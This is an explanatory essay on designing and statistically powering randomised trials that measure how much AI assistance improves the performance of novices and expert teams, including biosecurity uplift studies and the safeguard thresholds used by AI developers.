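Some researchers think formal statistical tests are the wrong goal for uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, makes this case using a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a harmless three-day task. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

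On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished the task. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the first-attempt gap would still occur by chance about half the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck. If AI mostly replaces an expert's advice, this help would have made AI look less useful than it would be to a novice with nobody to ask.

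The Los Alamos researchers argue that people and laboratories vary too much for hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each stage and how those people use AI. While preparing the pilot, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. This observation, which a success rate would not have captured, led them to suggest that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to give instructions for specific equipment.

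But description can't show how much AI changes the chance of success, or whether people would have made the same mistakes without it. The Los Alamos researchers say nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies, but Anthropic uses thresholds to decide what safeguards a model needs. A large trial is more suitable for such a decision, with detailed observation to help explain its result.

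Researchers can decide in advance how large a gain would be unacceptable and check whether the whole interval lies below it, rather than test whether the effect is exactly zero. RAND's interval of −1.2 to 0.8 would have been reassuring with a limit of 1 point but inconclusive with a limit of half a point.

If scores varied as much as RAND's did, a trial would need about 25 teams with AI and 25 without it to narrow the interval to half a point on either side of the estimate. With three people per team and 80 hours per person, it would take 150 people and 12,000 hours of work. A company that can't run such a trial in time can still apply the safeguards because it can't rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

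### What STREAM asks researchers to report

Large trials are of limited use to outsiders if companies leave out how they ran them. Version 1 of STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, mainly covers sets of test questions for AI models, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. Under that advice, researchers should report how they chose the task, how they recruited participants, what those people already knew, what training they received, which models and safeguards they had, and what the study was large enough to detect. Uplift studies would also benefit from one of STREAM's main criteria, which is that developers state what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they put this on record beforehand.

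McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information, a form of spillover. This could have happened in RAND's exercise, because all its participants came from RAND or the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Los Alamos also recruited colleagues, but kept them apart during the task.

In a study of groups, researchers need to allow sharing within each team but prevent it between teams. STREAM's advice is mostly about individuals and doesn't mention this distinction. It also doesn't recommend reporting the number of teams in each condition or the expertise on each team, and readers need both to judge a result like RAND's.

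### The comparison a threshold requires

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has changed, which affects what a trial needs to estimate. In April 2026, the threshold covered models that could significantly help attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". For that version, the estimand is the full-adoption effect among teams that already include an expert. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this definition if it was read literally, just by making such teams more productive.

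By September, the threshold covered models that could substitute for a world-leading specialist. To test whether a model can do this, researchers would compare teams that have AI but no such specialist with teams that have the specialist but no AI.

Suppose ordinary teams score 3 without AI and 6 with it, while teams with a leading specialist score 7 with or without it. The full-adoption effect for the specialist teams is zero, so the model would be well below the April threshold. But AI brings ordinary teams to within 1 point of the specialist teams, so the model might be close to the September threshold.

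None of the studies described here reliably estimates either quantity. RAND's exercise comes closest to the April version, because its teams were supposed to include someone with experience in biology. But its interval is wide, and it tested chatbots from 2023 with their safeguards in place. OpenAI's comparison of students who had AI with biologists who didn't is closest to the September version, but the participants worked alone and the biologists were not world-leading specialists. Anthropic's team exercise had no specialists working without AI, so it lacked the comparison that the company's new threshold requires.

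## How should a study of AI in expert teams be designed?

A trial could randomise who works together, how many people on each team have AI, and which people have it. No study described so far has done all three. Suppose a drug company has 200 experts, 40 in each of five roles: biologist, chemist, statistician, clinician and project lead. It wants to know what an AI assistant adds to teams of five with one person from each role, and it can spare everyone for about 14 weeks.

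### A trial of 40 teams

For the first two weeks, nobody has AI. Everyone does some tasks alone and some in a temporary team, because tests taken alone miss people who are good at working with others. Researchers can use the scores from these tasks to adjust for skill differences that remain by chance after AI access is randomly assigned. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) recommends also recording people's earlier experience with AI before anyone knows who will get it. In trials with fewer than 500 people, it advises randomizing separately within groups of people who have similar levels of skill and AI experience.

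The company then forms 40 teams by drawing one person at random from each role. Strong people can't choose to work with each other, so sorting can't explain why teams with AI do better.

The company then assigns AI licences by lottery. Twelve teams get none, eight get one, eight get four and twelve get five. To balance the roles, the company pairs each one-licence team with a four-licence team. If the chemist has the only licence in one, the chemist is the only person without a licence in the other. Half the people in each role then have AI, 100 in all. Enthusiasm and seniority don't affect who gets it, which removes selection bias. The mixed teams make it possible to measure spillovers.

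Baird and colleagues showed that intermediate saturations should be far apart if researchers want to know how spillovers grow with saturation. For teams of five and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, their formula gives 14% and 86%. One and four licences are the closest such a team can get. The drawback is that the company won't see a jump that happens at two or three licences.

The model version stays the same throughout, so an update can't explain a change in results. This can be hard to ensure. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. The company should get the developer to guarantee a fixed version, including its safety filters and tools. If that's impossible, it should at least make sure everyone's version changes on the same day. The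 comparison is still fair then, but it measures the effect of a changing product.

After six weeks, the company draws new teams and gives them new projects. Everyone who has AI keeps it and nobody else gets it, so the company can rebuild the same mix of 12, 8, 8 and 12 teams. If people with AI still do better among new colleagues, a few lucky matches are less likely to explain the result. Nobody loses AI, so carryover from a person's own use can't affect the group without it. People may still use tips from former teammates, so researchers should also analyse the first six weeks separately.

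The trial ends with a new task that everyone does alone and without AI. If people who had AI do worse on it than people who didn't, they have probably lost some skill, or at least some practice, by using AI. If they do better, they have learned something that lasts. *Principles and Guidelines* lists skill loss and over-reliance among the harms that researchers should plan to measure from the start.

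Each person is responsible for part of the team's project, and graders score both the parts and the whole without knowing who had AI. Everyone gets the same amount of time, because otherwise people might use AI to do better work instead of finishing sooner, as some developers in METR's second trial reported.

Some rival explanations remain. People know whether they have AI, which may change how hard they try. Some may refuse to take part without AI, though the company can reduce this by promising them access afterwards. Members of the control group may use AI secretly. The practitioners suggested locked-down laptops and an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

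### The regression

Researchers can analyse each person's scores from the two weeks without AI and the two six-week periods with one equation:

Y = person + period + bA + cS + dAS + u

Y is the person's score in that period. A is 1 if the person has AI and 0 otherwise. S is the share of the person's four colleagues who have it. The "person" term is constant for each individual and captures lasting skill. The "period" term captures whatever changes for everyone, such as practice at the job or harder projects. The term u is everything else.

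Suppose b is 6, c is −2 and d is −1, and a person in a team without AI scores 20. The table gives the average scores that the equation implies, leaving out differences between people and periods.

| Own AI | Colleagues with AI | People in each six-week period | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 of 4 | 60 | 20 |
| Yes | 0 of 4 | 8 | 26 |
| No | 1 of 4 | 32 | 19.5 |
| Yes | 3 of 4 | 32 | 23.75 |
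| No | 4 of 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Yes | 4 of 4 | 60 | 23 |

The coefficient b is the effect of having AI when no colleague has it, which raises a person's score from 20 to 26. The coefficient c is the effect on a person without AI when all four colleagues get it, which lowers the score from 20 to 18. Giving one colleague a licence has a quarter of that effect.

The coefficient d is how much the benefit of a person's own AI changes when all their colleagues have it too. Here the benefit falls from 6 points to 5 (23 − 18), so d is −1. If d were positive, AI would help people more when their colleagues also used it, for example because they could share prompts or drop an old procedure together.

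Adding the three coefficients gives the full-adoption effect, 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 points.

The equation leaves out colleagues' output to avoid the reflection problem. The coefficient c therefore covers every way colleagues' AI affects a person, whether through better answers, more work to check or pressure to keep up.

Researchers can also estimate b separately for each of the two six-week periods. The AI model is the same in both, so if the gap between people with and without AI widens, it is most likely because people have learned to use the AI better.

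The same chance events affect everyone on a team, and after the regrouping each person has belonged to two teams, so the usual margins of error would be too small. A simple remedy is to repeat the whole random assignment thousands of times on a computer, keeping the real scores. This shows how often chance alone would produce an effect as large as the one observed.

### How small an effect the trial can detect

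Two hundred participants is more than the median of 110 in the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners. But as in RAND's exercise, people working in teams provide less statistical information than the same number working alone.

Take the simplest version first, in which 20 teams have AI and 20 don't. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the 200 people count as 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 91. Measured in standard deviations of individual scores, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

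√[(1 + 4 × 0.3) × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.21

A study has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 0.05 level, when the effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.59 standard deviations. If the 200 people's outcomes were independent, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations would be enough.

An intraclass correlation of 0.3 is a cautious choice. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most are between 0 and 0.2, although the range is very wide. At 0.1, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.47. Randomly assigned teams should also have a lower correlation than ordinary ones, because strong people haven't chosen to work together. But if graders score only the team's joint product, the sample size is 40.

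Adjusting for baseline scores can recover much of the lost precision if teams stay together. According to *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials*, this adjustment reduces the required sample by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between teams' earlier and later averages. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the required sample by 49% or, with the same sample, lowers the smallest detectable effect from 0.59 to 0.42.

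How researchers use the baseline also matters. With a correlation of only 0.3, adjusting for the baseline gives 0.56, but subtracting each team's earlier score gives 0.70, because subtraction adds the baseline's noise to the result. Giving each person their own constant, as in the regression above, carries a similar risk, so if the baseline proves a poor predictor, researchers should replace the constants with an adjustment for baseline scores.

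Repeated tasks help when results vary a lot from one occasion to the next. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) recommends measuring noisy outcomes, such as business profits, several times to average out the noise. Repetition helps much less if a team has a chance advantage or disadvantage that lasts as long as the team does, so the company should regroup people.

The table shows the smallest detectable full-adoption effect, in standard deviations. It assumes that half the variation within teams comes from lasting differences in skill, and that the luck teammates share is independent each time teams change. The figures are slightly too low because they leave out the extra uncertainty from having few teams.

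| Comparison | At the 0.05 level | At the 0.005 level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent people with AI, 100 without | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 20 full-access teams, 20 without AI, one period | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 12 full-access teams, 12 without AI, one period | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| The same 24 teams for two periods | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| New teams in the second period | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Using 16 teams to study spillovers raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.59 to 0.76, and regrouping people into new teams for a second period lowers it to 0.56. A second period with the same teams would have lowered it very little. Adjusting for individual skill lowers it only slightly more, to about 0.53, because individual scores can't predict how well a new team will work together.

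Spillovers are harder to detect. Only eight people in each period have no AI while all their colleagues do, so the effect on them would have to be at least about 0.8 standard deviations to be detected. The interaction, d, would have to be at least about 1.1. The company should therefore specify in advance that the full-adoption effect is its main result and treat the estimate of d as exploratory.

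### The 0.005 standard

For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, a much stricter standard than most AI trials have used. It gives two reasons: early studies set precedents, and researchers in a new field have many ways to analyse their data. It also suggests choosing a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and warns that testing an interaction needs a sample about four times as large.

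METR's first trial would not have met this standard. It estimated a 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, which implies a p-value of about 0.03. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends describing the strength of such evidence in words like "suggestive" rather than simply calling it significant.

The 40-team trial would also be too small. A simple comparison of teams with and without AI would need about 147 teams, or more than 730 experts, to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.4 at the 0.005 level. At the 0.05 level, it would need 87 teams. Few organisations have 730 suitable experts, and fewer still could freely reassign them.

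The stricter level makes sense for a company that wants to advertise a productivity gain, but less so for a biosecurity regulator, which has more to fear from missing a real danger than from a false alarm. A regulator would do better to check whether the interval excludes an unacceptable gain. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests this kind of test for studies that expect little or no effect.

A 40-team trial is still worth running if others can combine its results with their own. To make this possible, researchers need to publish the intraclass correlation along with the averages and spread of the scores. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that trial reports often omit the figures others need to plan their own trials.

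The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. But they include one easy check, which is that researchers should be able to state their result in one sentence that names the people, the task, the AI, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. "AI makes our scientists 30% more productive" fails this check because it doesn't specify the task, the AI system, the comparison or the period.

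### A firm with 40 licences

If the company can afford only 40 licences, it could give them to everyone in eight teams and compare those teams with the other 32. In one period, it could detect a full-adoption effect as small as about 0.73 standard deviations, slightly smaller than it could detect with 12 teams on each side. But no team would be mixed, so the company could not separate the direct effect from spillovers.

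The company could instead give two licences to each of 20 teams and none to the other 20. It could then detect a spillover of about 0.62 on people without AI and measure the direct effect in teams with two licences, but it could not identify the full-adoption effect, because no team would have more than two. The company should equip whole teams if it expects to buy AI for everyone eventually, and spread the licences out if it will always have to ration them.

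Firms often introduce tools in stages anyway, so choosing at random which teams get them first takes little extra effort. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers underuse this opportunity. But once every team has the tool, the firm can no longer measure long-term effects.

### A laboratory where everyone uses AI

A laboratory where everyone already relies on AI would struggle to recruit a no-AI group. It can instead randomise access to a newer model and give everyone else the current one, as METR did with individuals in its fixed-task pilot. The rest of the 40-team design still works, but the coefficient b now measures the effect of having the newer model when colleagues have the older one, and c measures the effect of colleagues' upgrades on someone who hasn't upgraded.

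The laboratory can no longer identify AI's effect compared with no AI, for individuals or for teams. A large trial of public health insurance in India had a similar limitation. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* describes the trial, which offered insurance to 50%, 70% or 90% of the selected households in each of 436 villages. It could show how outcomes changed as the share rose, but it had no comparison villages without offers.

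The difference between two models is also likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. The simple comparison of teams would need about 345 teams to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the 0.05 level. A laboratory with 40 teams should therefore expect to detect only a large difference between models.

In a trial that compares a newer model with an older one, the final task without AI can show whether using the newer model left people more or less able to work alone than using the older one. It can't show whether everyone had already lost skills before the trial began.

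### A biosecurity trial with 12 experts

Experts are especially scarce in biosecurity. Gupta and colleagues list earlier studies, including trials with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants, many of whom were not experts. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they have to use students or professionals, whose motives are different.

Suppose researchers can find 12 suitable biologists and many novices. If each biologist joined one team and half the teams had AI, the study could detect only effects of at least 1.6 standard deviations of team scores. A better plan is for each biologist to work on four tasks, each time with two new novices. Researchers would randomly choose two of each biologist's four tasks to be done with AI, and rotate the tasks so that neither condition gets the easier ones.

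This gives 48 teams, and researchers can compare each biologist's teams that have AI with those that don't. If half the variation in team scores comes from lasting differences between biologists, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.57. The confidence interval would extend about 0.4 on either side of the estimate, which might be narrow enough to rule out a large danger.

With this design, researchers can no longer separate AI's immediate effect from carryover among the biologists. The novices don't have this problem because they take part only once. Researchers also can't separate direct effects from spillovers, because either everyone on a team has AI or no one does.

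The trial can't show whether AI can replace an expert either, because every team includes an expert. To find out, researchers would have to add teams made up only of novices with AI. This is the comparison that matters for Anthropic's newer threshold, and it requires no additional experts.

An average over 12 biologists may not apply to a group with a different specialist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends detailed records, which would also be useful with so few experts, for instance if one biologist's teams account for most of the gain.

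### Do models change too fast for trials?

A 14-week trial also needs months of recruitment beforehand and grading afterward, so its estimate may be precise but apply to a model that few people still use. Paskov and colleagues report that rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or even years. Researchers also can't easily repeat such a study for a new model. One practitioner pointed out that if a reviewer asks about a different model, researchers need a whole new group of participants to answer.

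Using the same model version throughout a study keeps the comparison consistent but guarantees that the result describes an old model. Researchers could instead let the model update and measure the effect of having a subscription, but then they couldn't tell whether a change in the effect came from people learning to use the AI or from the updates.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using benchmark-based tests as a stand-in for uplift, alongside human trials of the most important scenarios. METR similarly proposes running quick tests between in-depth trials and checking one against the other. But even if a test of AI alone correctly ranks the models that have been through trials, it won't show whether a colleague spends an extra day a week checking the AI's work.

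Another option is to keep the same pool of experts and tasks ready, and run a smaller trial whenever an important model comes out. This saves on recruitment and developing tasks. Researchers would still need a new control group each time, because people change too. One practitioner warned that the same participants would perform differently six months later just because they had become more used to AI.

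If researchers compare each model only with the one before it, they may overlook a large change that happens gradually. Suppose a regulator acts only if a new model improves performance by at least 20%. If five models in a row each add 15%, none of them triggers action, but together they double performance (1.15⁵ = 2.01). Researchers can avoid this by also making some comparisons with a fixed reference, such as no AI or a model that they can still run years later.

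How quickly a trial's results go out of date also depends on what it measures. The estimated size of the direct effect may be out of date within months. The intraclass correlation may stay useful for longer because it depends more on how people work together. The same may be true of the amount of checking that falls on colleagues, although better models could reduce it. If a trial finds that one person's use of AI creates work for the rest of the team, a company has reason to look for the same problem with the next model, though the size of the effect may differ.

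Some decisions must be made before a trial can finish. Paskov and colleagues suggest combining trial results with forecasts and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than researchers can answer it with a study. Developers have the strongest reason to combine these methods before they release a model that people can download and keep.
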